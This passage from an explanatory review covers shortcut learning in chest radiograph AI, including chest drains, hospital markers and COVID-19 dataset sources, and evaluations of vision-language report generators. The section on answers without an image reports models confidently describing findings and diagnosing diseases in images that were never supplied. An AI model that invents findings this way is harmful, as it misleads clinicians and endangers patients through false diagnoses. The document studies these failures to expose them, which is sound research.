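| Pneumothorax, drain | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| **Accuracy of the drain detector** | **75%** | **50%** | **25%** |

A network could learn to find the edge of the collapsed lung instead, but the drain is easier to find. A large drain is several pixels wide even in a shrunken image, while the lung edge is a faint line that may be only one pixel wide.

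Once the network has learned to detect drains, images with drains also do less to teach it to detect the lung edge. Under the penalty formula, training adjusts the network's output for each image in proportion to the gap between the image's score and its label. For a pneumothorax with a score of 0.5, the gap is 0.5. In these data, a drain alone justifies a score of 0.75, which halves the gap to 0.25. If 95% of patients with drains had a pneumothorax, the gap would shrink to 0.05, and the adjustment for each pneumothorax with a drain would be a tenth of its original size.

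Even a network that has learned to recognize the lung edge will do better in training if it also uses the drain. In the training data, the odds of a pneumothorax are 3 to 1 with a drain and 1 to 3 without one. To minimize the training penalty, the network has to combine these odds with the evidence in the lungs. A patient with an untreated pneumothorax will then score higher than a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax only if the evidence in the lungs favors the untreated patient by more than 9 to 1. A subtle pneumothorax may not provide evidence that strong.

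Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested this with a DenseNet trained on 2,307 CheXpert images in the proportions in the first column. When the patients with pneumothorax had drains and the others did not, its AUROC was 0.995. When only the patients without pneumothorax had drains, its AUROC was 0.23, so it usually scored a patient without pneumothorax higher than a patient with it.

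A network that detected only drains would have scored 0 on that second comparison, so this one had learned something about the lungs too. Adjusting its scores for the drain, without retraining it, brought both AUROCs to 0.73. The test set had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from another network that also made mistakes. On a second dataset, the two AUROCs were 0.99 and 0.50.

### Chest drains in real datasets

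The best-known evidence comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which studied an existing DenseNet trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. He then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain.

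The network's AUROC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictive value was 90% for cases with drains and 60% for those without. Finding this failure required someone who knew what a chest drain was to examine the errors, but it didn't require looking inside the network.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothoraces had drains, which doesn't quite fit their other figures. If they compared the cases with and without drains against the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC should be the weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, which is 0.91 at 80%, not 0.87. In the labels used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the official ChestX-ray14 test set (63%) have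 drains, which would give an overall AUROC of 0.88. The true share may therefore be lower than 80%, but this doesn't affect the gap between 0.94 and 0.77.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with networks trained on CheXpert. Two data science students learned what drains look like and labeled images until they had found 300 pneumothoraces with one. The researchers then built three test sets, which differed only in how many of the pneumothoraces had drains. The AUROC of a pure drain detector, which follows from the counts, is included for comparison:

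| | Mixed | All with drains | None with drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 150 | 300 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| **AUROC, pure drain detector** | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **AUROC, network on CheXpert** | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| **AUROC, network on ChestX-ray14** | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The networks clearly used more than drains. On CheXpert they scored well above 0.5 without drains, and well below 1 when drains alone would have given a perfect score. But drains still affected their scores, especially on images from the other hospital. More training data didn't remove this difference, which was 0.10 on CheXpert with 4,000 training images and 0.08 with 24,000.

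A gap like this could also arise because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which may be easier to see. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *Slicing Through Bias* that this isn't the whole explanation, since their networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even among patients who had no pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen's AUROC of 0.23 is also hard to explain by difficulty, because a network that just could not detect pneumothorax in the untreated cases would score about 0.5.

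### What newer models do with drains

Many newer models learn from pairs of images and reports instead of a fixed list of labels. One method, CLIP, trains one network to turn images into lists of numbers and another to do the same for text, so that an image and its report end up with similar lists. A user can then compare a radiograph with phrases such as "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings" to see which fits better. This training does nothing to remove shortcuts, because a report that mentions a pneumothorax often accompanies an image that shows a chest drain.

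*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six CLIP-based models on ChestX-ray14. Five detected pneumothorax better in patients with chest drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure based on precision and recall, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not, but it could hardly detect pneumothorax at all. In the same study, its AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

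Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for MedCLIP, one of the other five. A simple classifier they trained on the output of its image network had an AUROC of 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without. But they compared patients only with others in the same group, drained or undrained. A pure drain detector would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap, so a small gap in this test doesn't show that a model ignores drains. The drain labels for patients without pneumothorax were also unreliable. Three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues checked showed a drain but were labeled "no drain".

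Kina and Petersen's test, which compares drained patients without pneumothorax with undrained patients who have it, is better at exposing a shortcut. They ran it on two large general medical image models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, leaving the models unchanged and training only a small classifier on top. The AUROC was about 0.90 when drain and label agreed, and between 0.57 and 0.64 when they disagreed. That is still a large drop, though much better than the DenseNet's 0.23. The small classifier learned the shortcut from data in which drains predicted the label, using features from the general models that contained enough information to recognize a drain.

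Not every pneumothorax model has this weakness. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes one that performed similarly on images without chest tubes, in a test set checked by radiologists. Its developers also searched 20,000 studies for cases where the model found a pneumothorax that the radiology report did not mention, and a radiologist confirmed nine of them. That is a small number, but a model that only detected drains would be least able to find such cases.

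Like chest drains, pacemakers could act as a shortcut. A model might use a pacemaker to predict cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) because many people with pacemakers have heart disease. No study appears to have measured how much cardiomegaly models depend on pacemakers.

### How drains and wires can separate men from women

Several research groups had found that chest X-ray networks perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Anatomy was one suspected cause, but an earlier study had ruled out breast shadows. Olesen and colleagues found a different explanation for the performance gap on pneumothorax.

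In the CheXpert images with drain labels, about half of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, whether they were men or women. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had a drain but only 14.7% of the women. A network that relies on drains will therefore raise more false alarms in men. For a detector that only answers yes or no,

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of diseased patients flagged − share of other patients flagged) / 2

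A model that detected only chest drains would score 0.64 for men (0.5 + (0.505 − 0.230)/2) and 0.68 for women (0.5 + (0.502 − 0.147)/2), without using any information about the patient's sex or lungs.

Olesen and colleagues tested this by comparing men and women in two versions of the CheXpert test set. The networks' AUROCs differed significantly between the sexes when drains occurred at their natural rates (p < 0.001), but not when men and women had equal rates of drains (p > 0.1). This suggests that drains caused much of the gap, though a test set of under a thousand images could have missed a smaller remaining difference. The groups on which the network did best and worst also had different accompanying diseases, which might have contributed.

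Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also found higher AUROCs for women than for men. Drains couldn't have caused that gap by triggering extra false alarms in men, because none of the test patients without a pneumothorax had a drain.

In a second experiment, Olesen and colleagues looked at atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. They used a program to group similar images, then looked at the groups on which the network had done best and worst. The most obvious difference was the wires of heart monitors (ECG wires), which they counted in 100 images from each group:

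| | Network did best | Network did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis: images with ECG wires | 99% | 50% |
| No atelectasis: images with ECG wires | 10% | 95% |

The network was apparently treating the wires as evidence of atelectasis, since it did well on patients with the disease and wires but badly on healthy patients with wires. Olesen and colleagues suggest that this could produce another gap between men and women if one sex has wires more often, but they did not test it. They also labeled the wires themselves, and they are not radiologists.

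### Bedside images and the hospital's own marks

Patients who have a portable AP image are usually too ill to go to the radiology department, so the projection alone is a sign of a sicker patient. A network can easily recognize the projection from the larger heart shadow or a label such as "portable".

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that a network can detect very accurately where an image came from. They used 158,323 radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. One neural network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Another distinguished portable images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with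 no errors in 6,254 images.

Both abilities could help a network predict pneumonia. Labels were positive for 34.2% of Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of NIH images and 1.0% of Indiana images. Within Mount Sinai, the rate was 41.1% for portable images from the wards and 32.8% for those from the emergency department. The hospitals differed in their patients and in how their images were labeled. The software for Mount Sinai counted a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

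Zech and colleagues then trained networks to detect pneumonia, using images from one hospital or both. The AUROCs were:

| Tested on | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai, pooled | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Indiana | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The network that scored 0.93 on the pooled images scored only 0.73 and 0.81 within the individual hospitals. On the pooled images, it could also raise its score by rating Mount Sinai patients higher than NIH patients. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86. Such a ranking would not help a doctor at Mount Sinai, whose patients are all at that hospital.

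To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% had pneumonia in every set, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
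| 5% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

As the hospital became a more useful cue, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals and tended to do worse on images from Indiana. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by almost 0.1. The improvement at the original two hospitals is much more certain.

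Zech and colleagues used heat maps to find out how the network recognized the hospital. The areas that influenced it most included the metal markers that staff place in a corner of the image to show left and right. Removing the markers wouldn't have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 squares on average. Differences in how the hospitals process and compress their images could leave such traces everywhere. The researchers learned how the network distinguished the two departments at Mount Sinai only when they looked at the images themselves. The emergency department used machines from another manufacturer, and the archive stored the images from those machines with black and white reversed.

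A 2026 result fits the same pattern. Pedersen and colleagues trained their MedCLIP classifier to detect pneumothorax in PadChest, a Spanish dataset with images from two makes of X-ray machine. In the training data, pneumothorax appeared in 0.64% of images from Philips machines and 0.08% of images from the other make. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80 on Philips images and 0.85 on the others, but 0.88 on both together. The higher combined score suggests that the classifier benefited from telling the machines apart. The evidence is weak, however, because only 82 test images showed a pneumothorax, four of them from the other make.

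### COVID-19 models that recognized the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few radiographs of patients with the disease. Many researchers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections matched the label perfectly. A network could then get every training case right by recognizing which collection an image came from.

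DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this approach. Their first dataset combined 408 radiographs from a public collection, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 older images from ChestX-ray14. The second combined 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 images from PadChest, which comes from one hospital in the same region. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

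DeGrave and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the dataset used for training, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset failed in the same way, even though it was expected to be safer because both of its parts came from the same region. Simpler networks did no better on outside data. The drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

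DeGrave and colleagues first made heat maps to find the cues. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. They then trained a second kind of network to make negative images resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It made the lungs whiter or darker, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders.

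These methods only suggested which cues mattered, so the researchers tested the cues by editing the images. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network also used other cues. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up into the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%. As a check, they tried as many as 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Markers and position can therefore change the output greatly, but three examples are too few to show how often they determine it.

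The AP projection was another possible cue. In the Spanish dataset, 58% of the COVID-19 images were AP, compared with 5% of the others, so a program that recognized only the projection would have an AUROC of about 0.77. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize the projection and the patient's sex in images from hospitals they had not trained on. A network that uses such a cue may do well in an outside test if the cue is linked to the disease there as well. A good score at a second hospital therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the lungs.

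Researchers have since built COVID-19 datasets more carefully, and models score lower on them. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) used images from a single institution. Their model's AUROC was 0.76, and it fell to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that covered a longer period. The earlier networks probably reached 0.99 mostly by recognizing the source of the images, although the patients and the difficulty of the cases also differed between the studies.

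*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. The method uses detectors built for particular cues, such as sharpness and contrast, and tests whether they can tell positive from negative images. They could do so in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. The method checks only for cues that someone has built a detector for.

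### What networks can classify without the lungs

Another way to look for shortcuts, without having to guess the cue in advance, is to hide the lungs and see which findings a network can still detect. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) did this with 93,203 frontal images from PadChest and five findings: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and pleural effusion.

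They trained one set of networks on images with a blacked-out rectangle covering both lungs. The rectangle also covers most of the heart, leaving mainly the neck, shoulders, arms, upper abdomen and edges of the image. On new PadChest images with the same area blacked out, the AUROC was at least 0.85 for pleural effusion. It was lowest for pneumonia, at 0.74, about the same as the NIH network of Zech and colleagues achieved at its own hospital with the lungs visible.

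The remaining parts of the image may show a patient's age and build, whether the patient was in bed, and any tubes or wires. All of these can be linked to disease. The test shows that the dataset contains strong cues outside the lungs, but it doesn't show that a network trained on complete images would use them.

Sourget and colleagues trained networks on complete images and tested them on masked ones. For pleural effusion, the AUROC was 0.86 when the mask followed the outline of the lungs and hid only them, and 0.47 when it hid everything else. Effusion is an unusual case because the fluid lies around the lung, so a mask that follows the lung's outline may cut the fluid off or leave its shape visible. These two results therefore don't prove that the networks ignored the lungs. When the researchers kept the whole rectangle around the lungs, the AUROC was 0.91, so the networks could classify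 effusion either from the area around the lungs or from the rest of the image.

The networks trained without the lungs did poorly on ChestX-ray14, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58, possibly because they had learned cues specific to PadChest. But the researchers tested them on complete images, which looked very different from the masked training images, and that alone could have lowered the scores. Networks trained on complete images also did badly on ChestX-ray14, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.72.

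### When a cue is fair evidence

Doctors routinely use information from outside the lungs. A radiologist who knows that a patient is 80 and in intensive care is right to consider pneumonia more likely, and a network that infers those facts from the image is also using real evidence. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that a network might infer that a patient is elderly and therefore raise the probability of COVID-19. He called such a shortcut "not wrong per se", but unexpected and not transparent.

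A cue is legitimate only if its link to the disease holds where and when the model will be used. Age meets this condition for many diseases, but the style of a left-right marker does not, because it could change when the hospital buys new markers.

The cue also has to differ among the patients the model is comparing. If a hospital uses a model to decide which of the day's radiographs a radiologist should read first, moving portable images up the list is reasonable, because those patients are sicker on average. In an intensive care unit, where nearly every image is portable, the same cue can't help rank patients. It may raise all their scores and cause more false alarms.

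Even when a patient's age and ward help predict disease, a model score that reflects them can mislead a doctor who already knows them, because the doctor may count them twice. This matters less if a program uses the score only to sort images and no doctor treats it as a diagnosis.

The chest drain shortcut fails for a more basic reason, which is that doctors insert drains after the diagnosis. In the training data, patients without a drain are less likely to have a pneumothorax. But patients who have just arrived in an emergency department don't have drains, whether or not they have a pneumothorax, so the absence of a drain doesn't help a model rule out the condition.

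Suppose that, judging by the lungs alone, one such patient has even odds of a pneumothorax. A network trained on the data in the first table would multiply those odds by 1/3 because there is no drain, which gives a probability of 25%. With a threshold of 0.5, it would miss this patient, who needs help. If a patient on a ward had equally ambiguous lungs and a drain, the network would multiply the odds by 3, which gives 75%, and alert doctors to a patient they were already treating.

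Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually much less dangerous. A model that relies on drains could also pass a test at a second hospital, because doctors there use drains too. For a tool meant to find new cases, the study's AUROC of 0.77 without drains is therefore more relevant than the overall 0.87.

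## Report-writing and general-purpose models on hard radiographs

Vision-language models take in images and text and write text in reply. Some draft whole radiology reports, and others are general-purpose chatbots that also accept radiographs. These models can pick up shortcuts from the image, such as a chest drain, and also from the text, such as the doctor's reason for ordering the radiograph, the report on an earlier one, or the user's question.

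### How an image becomes a report

An image encoder divides the radiograph into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model receives a single sequence containing the patches, any side view or earlier radiograph, and the accompanying text. It writes the report one word or part of a word at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next word or part.

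*Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), a study of how to evaluate model-written reports, gave MAIRA-2 a frontal and a side view when both existed, but gave Google's MedGemma-4B only the frontal view. Both models also received the parts of the original report that explain why the doctor ordered the image, how staff took it, and which earlier images the radiologist used for comparison.

The company Harrison.ai trains its model in three stages, according to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. The first stage uses radiology reports alone, so the language model learns what radiologists usually write before it processes any images. The second trains the image encoder to match images with text.

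A model learns to write reports by minimizing the penalty

L = −Σ log p(next word | earlier words, image, other text)

summed over all the words in the report. Suppose that 3% of reports describe a pneumothorax and the rest state that there is none. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no pneumothorax" a probability of 97% has an average penalty of only 0.13 for that statement. Even perfect detection of pneumothorax could save no more than this, so training may put little pressure on the model to find rare diseases.

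A model trained this way can state what is usual, write what the accompanying text suggests, or describe findings that aren't in the image. It can also invent comparisons, because training on reports without the earlier images may teach it to write phrases such as "decreased edema".

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes sample reports by Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model. One passage calls aspiration pneumonia "a primary consideration" because the clinical indication mentioned aspiration, the inhaling of material such as vomit. Using the indication this way is sensible, but aspiration can also cause leakage edema, and the sentence gives no image finding that favors pneumonia.

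AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study in which readers rejected fewer correct suggestions when the model gave a better rationale, but also accepted more incorrect ones. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept the incorrect suggestions.

### Draft reports in late 2026

Radiologists already use these models on a large scale, partly through research programs. Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced in November 2026 that models from its AI lab, Cognita, had drafted nearly 8 million reports by October 22, about 6.3 million of them for X-rays. Radiologists at its parent company, Radiology Partners, review, edit and sign the drafts under a research protocol. The models are not yet for sale in the United States. In March, the Food and Drug Administration gave Cognita's chest X-ray model Breakthrough Device status,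 which is meant to speed up its review.

Mosaic also ran the models on 100,000 chest radiographs that radiologists had read without AI. Panels of radiologists reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the models' draft report, the original report or both had flagged a finding. The panels did not know which report had flagged it. Across ten conditions, the models increased the number of confirmed findings by an average of 43.4%, including 46.5% for pneumothorax and 57.5% for nodules or masses. Reviewers rated 91.2% of the drafts free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports.

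These are company figures from an internal study, and the detection figure counts only the findings the models added. If radiologists had reported 200 pneumothoraces and the models found 93 others, the increase would be 46.5% even if the models had missed 50 of the original 200. The reference standard was radiologists' judgment, so a skin fold that both the model and the panel mistook for a pneumothorax would count as an extra detection. Mosaic gives no separate results for skin folds, badly positioned patients, pneumothoraces without drains, or different causes of edema.

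Aidoc, another company, tested how radiologists performed with its First Read drafts. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Subspecialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which ones involved First Read. They found clinically significant discrepancies in 3.3% of chest X-ray reports written with the tool and 4.8% of those written without it. An overall rate like this could improve even if the tool made readers worse on a rare mimic.

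An earlier study at Northwestern Medicine comes closer to testing hard cases. The hospital network used its tool on live cases in 2024. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025) gives the number of hospitals as 11. The study covered nearly 24,000 radiographs of all parts of the body, half of them read with AI drafts. Reading times averaged 160 seconds with the drafts and 189 seconds without them, according to Applied Radiology's *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy*. A peer review of 800 cases found no difference in accuracy.

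The Northwestern team also screened almost 98,000 studies for unexpected pneumothoraces. The model missed more than a quarter of them (sensitivity was 72.7%), and its specificity of 99.9% implies roughly 100 false alarms. Few of these patients are likely to have had a drain already, so the model probably couldn't rely much on drains as a shortcut.

Other models are much weaker. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a 2026 test of six models on 247 chest radiographs. The best, LLaVA-Rad, found 27% of the nodules, and the worst found one of 154. The researchers had not adapted the models to the task. It is therefore hard to generalize from Mosaic's results to other vision-language models, or the reverse.

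### General-purpose models on difficult cases

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, introduced a test of 50 difficult cases, which include CT and MRI scans as well as radiographs. The team keeps the cases private, so models are unlikely to have learned the answers from the internet. Two months later, it tested a newer model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. A second version of the test followed in July 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* gives the results:

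| Test | Date | Top-scoring model | Model's score | Radiologists' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE, 50 cases | September 2025 | GPT-5 | 30% | 83% |
| RadLE, 50 cases | November 2025 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51–57% | 83% |
| RadLE 2.0, 200 cases | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 758 of 2,000 | 988.7 of 2,000 |

The lower Gemini score comes from a single run in its web interface, and the higher one is the average of three runs that used more computation. Radiology trainees scored 45% on the same cases.

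The last row gives RadLE 2.0 scores, not accuracies. RadLE 2.0 adds points for confident correct answers, subtracts equally many for confident wrong ones, and gives zero for "I don't know". If each case is worth up to 10 points, a model that gives 120 correct and 80 wrong answers, all with full confidence, would score 400. Answering "I don't know" on 60 of the cases it got wrong would raise its score to 1,000.

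Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy among the models in July, close to the radiologists' accuracy, but Claude Fable 5 ranked first when scoring included confidence. Open-weight models (those anyone can download) and specialized medical models did worse. They attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since, so these scores describe the field as of mid-2026. The scores also cover many body parts and types of scan, so a model could do well overall and still read bedside chest radiographs poorly.

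*Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026) reports a better result for the company's specialized model, which had a median score of 86.5 on the FRCR 2B Short Case, a British radiology exam with an average pass mark of 73.2. No other model the company tested passed. The pass mark is the minimum for a trainee to qualify, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with an experienced radiologist.

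### Answers without an image

A model's score can't be evidence that it reads radiographs if it gives the same answers without them. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images they had not supplied. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". Every model tested described details of the missing images, without expressing any doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors.

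The invented findings were often serious. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a chest radiograph or other medical image that didn't exist. Overall, the model named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. In a hospital, a failed upload could therefore produce a convincing report of a disease.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs, with the images removed. On a private test set, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in the questions and answer options, so the benchmark is a poor test of reading images.

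On six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they received no images. Guessing alone can account for much of this. For example, VQA-RAD includes yes-or-no questions. If a model answered 70% of these correctly with images, random guessing would still get 50% right, or 71% of the model's original accuracy.

The choice of benchmark also matters. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from two sets of medical journal questions. Scores dropped sharply on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions but stayed relatively stable on the *JAMA* questions, many of which the models could apparently answer from the patient descriptions alone.

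Some models hardly use the image in certain tests. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) cites a result in which LLaVA-Rad's answers with and without the image agreed 99.1% of the time. LLaVA-Rad also did best in the nodule test.

### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

Removing the image gives models an unusual input. Some refuse to answer, and others answer "no" to everything. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues therefore also replaced each radiograph with a real one from another patient and kept the question the same.

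They made two kinds of swap. If the original patient had edema and the question was about edema, one replacement came from another patient with edema and the other from a patient without it. A model that relies on the image should mostly keep its correct answers in the first swap and change them in the second. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions:

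| System | Correct answers kept, same finding | Correct answers changed, opposite finding | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 78% | 54% | 69% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74% | 48% | 65% | 61% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86% | 15% | 47% | 49% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 48% | 50% |
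| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 100% | 0% | 55% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 100% | 0% | 41% | 43% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 82% | 60% | 72% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%. The figures for the RAD-DINO classifier cover fewer questions because it could not process questions about a sentence from a report.

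LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it reversed, so its answers didn't depend on the finding. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 used the image, but when the finding reversed, they left about half of their previously correct answers unchanged, even though those answers were now wrong.

The text-only version of MedGemma scored higher overall than two models that received the image. It usually answered "yes", so it was right 92% of the time on the 452 questions where the finding was always present. The RAD-DINO classifier, which has no language model, had the highest balanced accuracy. Adding a language model to an image encoder therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, though this classifier had the advantage of being trained on the specific findings.

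A changed answer doesn't prove that the model detected the disease. The replacement image might also differ in drains, wires or projection, and a model could then change its answer by using a shortcut, as CLIP-based models do with drains. Lotfinia and colleagues tested for the effect of projection by separately analyzing the questions where all three images had the same projection. A model's answers should change more often when the finding reverses than when it stays the same. For the four systems that used the image, the gap between these two rates was 23 to 42 percentage points on all the questions about findings and 16 to 34 on the restricted set. The drop is consistent with some reliance on projection, but the restricted set also contained different cases.

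They then blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 72% of Gemma's correct answers on PA images but only 21% on AP images. The mix of findings differed between the two projections, so the gap may not reflect a weakness on bedside images.

For edema, hiding the marked area changed 70% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers and 50% of Gemma's. Hiding an equal area elsewhere, usually on the other side of the chest, also changed many answers, so the first result may not show that the models relied on the marked area. However, edema often affects both lungs, so the second mask may have hidden edema too. The radiologists who checked the marked areas considered almost none of the edema markings accurate.

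Two radiologists answered 200 of the questions, half of them about patients with the finding, and got 86% and 82% right. The systems scored between 50% and 73%. For patients without the finding, the systems that used the image still answered "yes" 40% to 49% of the time. Lotfinia and colleagues chose a separate set of 80 cases to cover different levels of difficulty. Every patient in this set had the finding, so LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes". Three radiologists scored 59% to 81% on the same cases.

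Researchers at IIIT Hyderabad in India removed a different input, the diagnosis, and tested whether the heat maps of four vision-language models matched the areas radiologists had marked as diseased. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that the maps matched less well without the diagnosis. A model may therefore produce a diagnosis first and then highlight where that disease usually occurs.

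*Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that on typical cases the models' heat maps were no more accurate than templates showing where each disease occurs on average. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, located the disease better than the templates, but only on unusual cases. A test made up of typical cases could not have shown whether a model was finding the disease in the image or just marking where it usually occurs.

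### The cause of edema, with and without the patient's notes

No published study appears to have tested whether vision-language models can name the cause of edema, with and without clinical notes, against an independent reference standard. Reading a model's explanation is no substitute for such a test. The sample output in *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* describes widespread edema as typical of a cardiac cause, but Mann describes leakage edema as typically diffuse. This part of the explanation therefore does little to separate the two causes, even though the explanation sounds like a radiologist's.

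Notes should help, as clinical data did in the small study by Stubblefield and colleagues. A note can record that the patient has sepsis, has received liters of fluid or had a normal echocardiogram that morning.

The same notes can become a shortcut. Suppose 80% of edema patients with a history of heart failure have a cardiac cause this time. A model that ignores their radiographs and always answers "cardiogenic" will be right for 80% of them, but wrong for every one who now has ARDS.

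Accuracy alone may not expose this shortcut. Suppose that the image points to the right cause 70% of the time, whichever cause it is, and that its evidence is independent of the notes. The notes give odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a cardiac cause, or a probability of 80%. An image that points to the heart multiplies those odds by 70/30, which raises the probability to 90%. An image that points to leakage divides them by 70/30, which lowers it to 63%. A cardiac cause is the better guess in both cases, so a model that combined the evidence perfectly would give the same answers as one that ignored the image. The models would differ only in their probabilities, with the first giving 90% or 63% depending on the image and the second always giving 80%.

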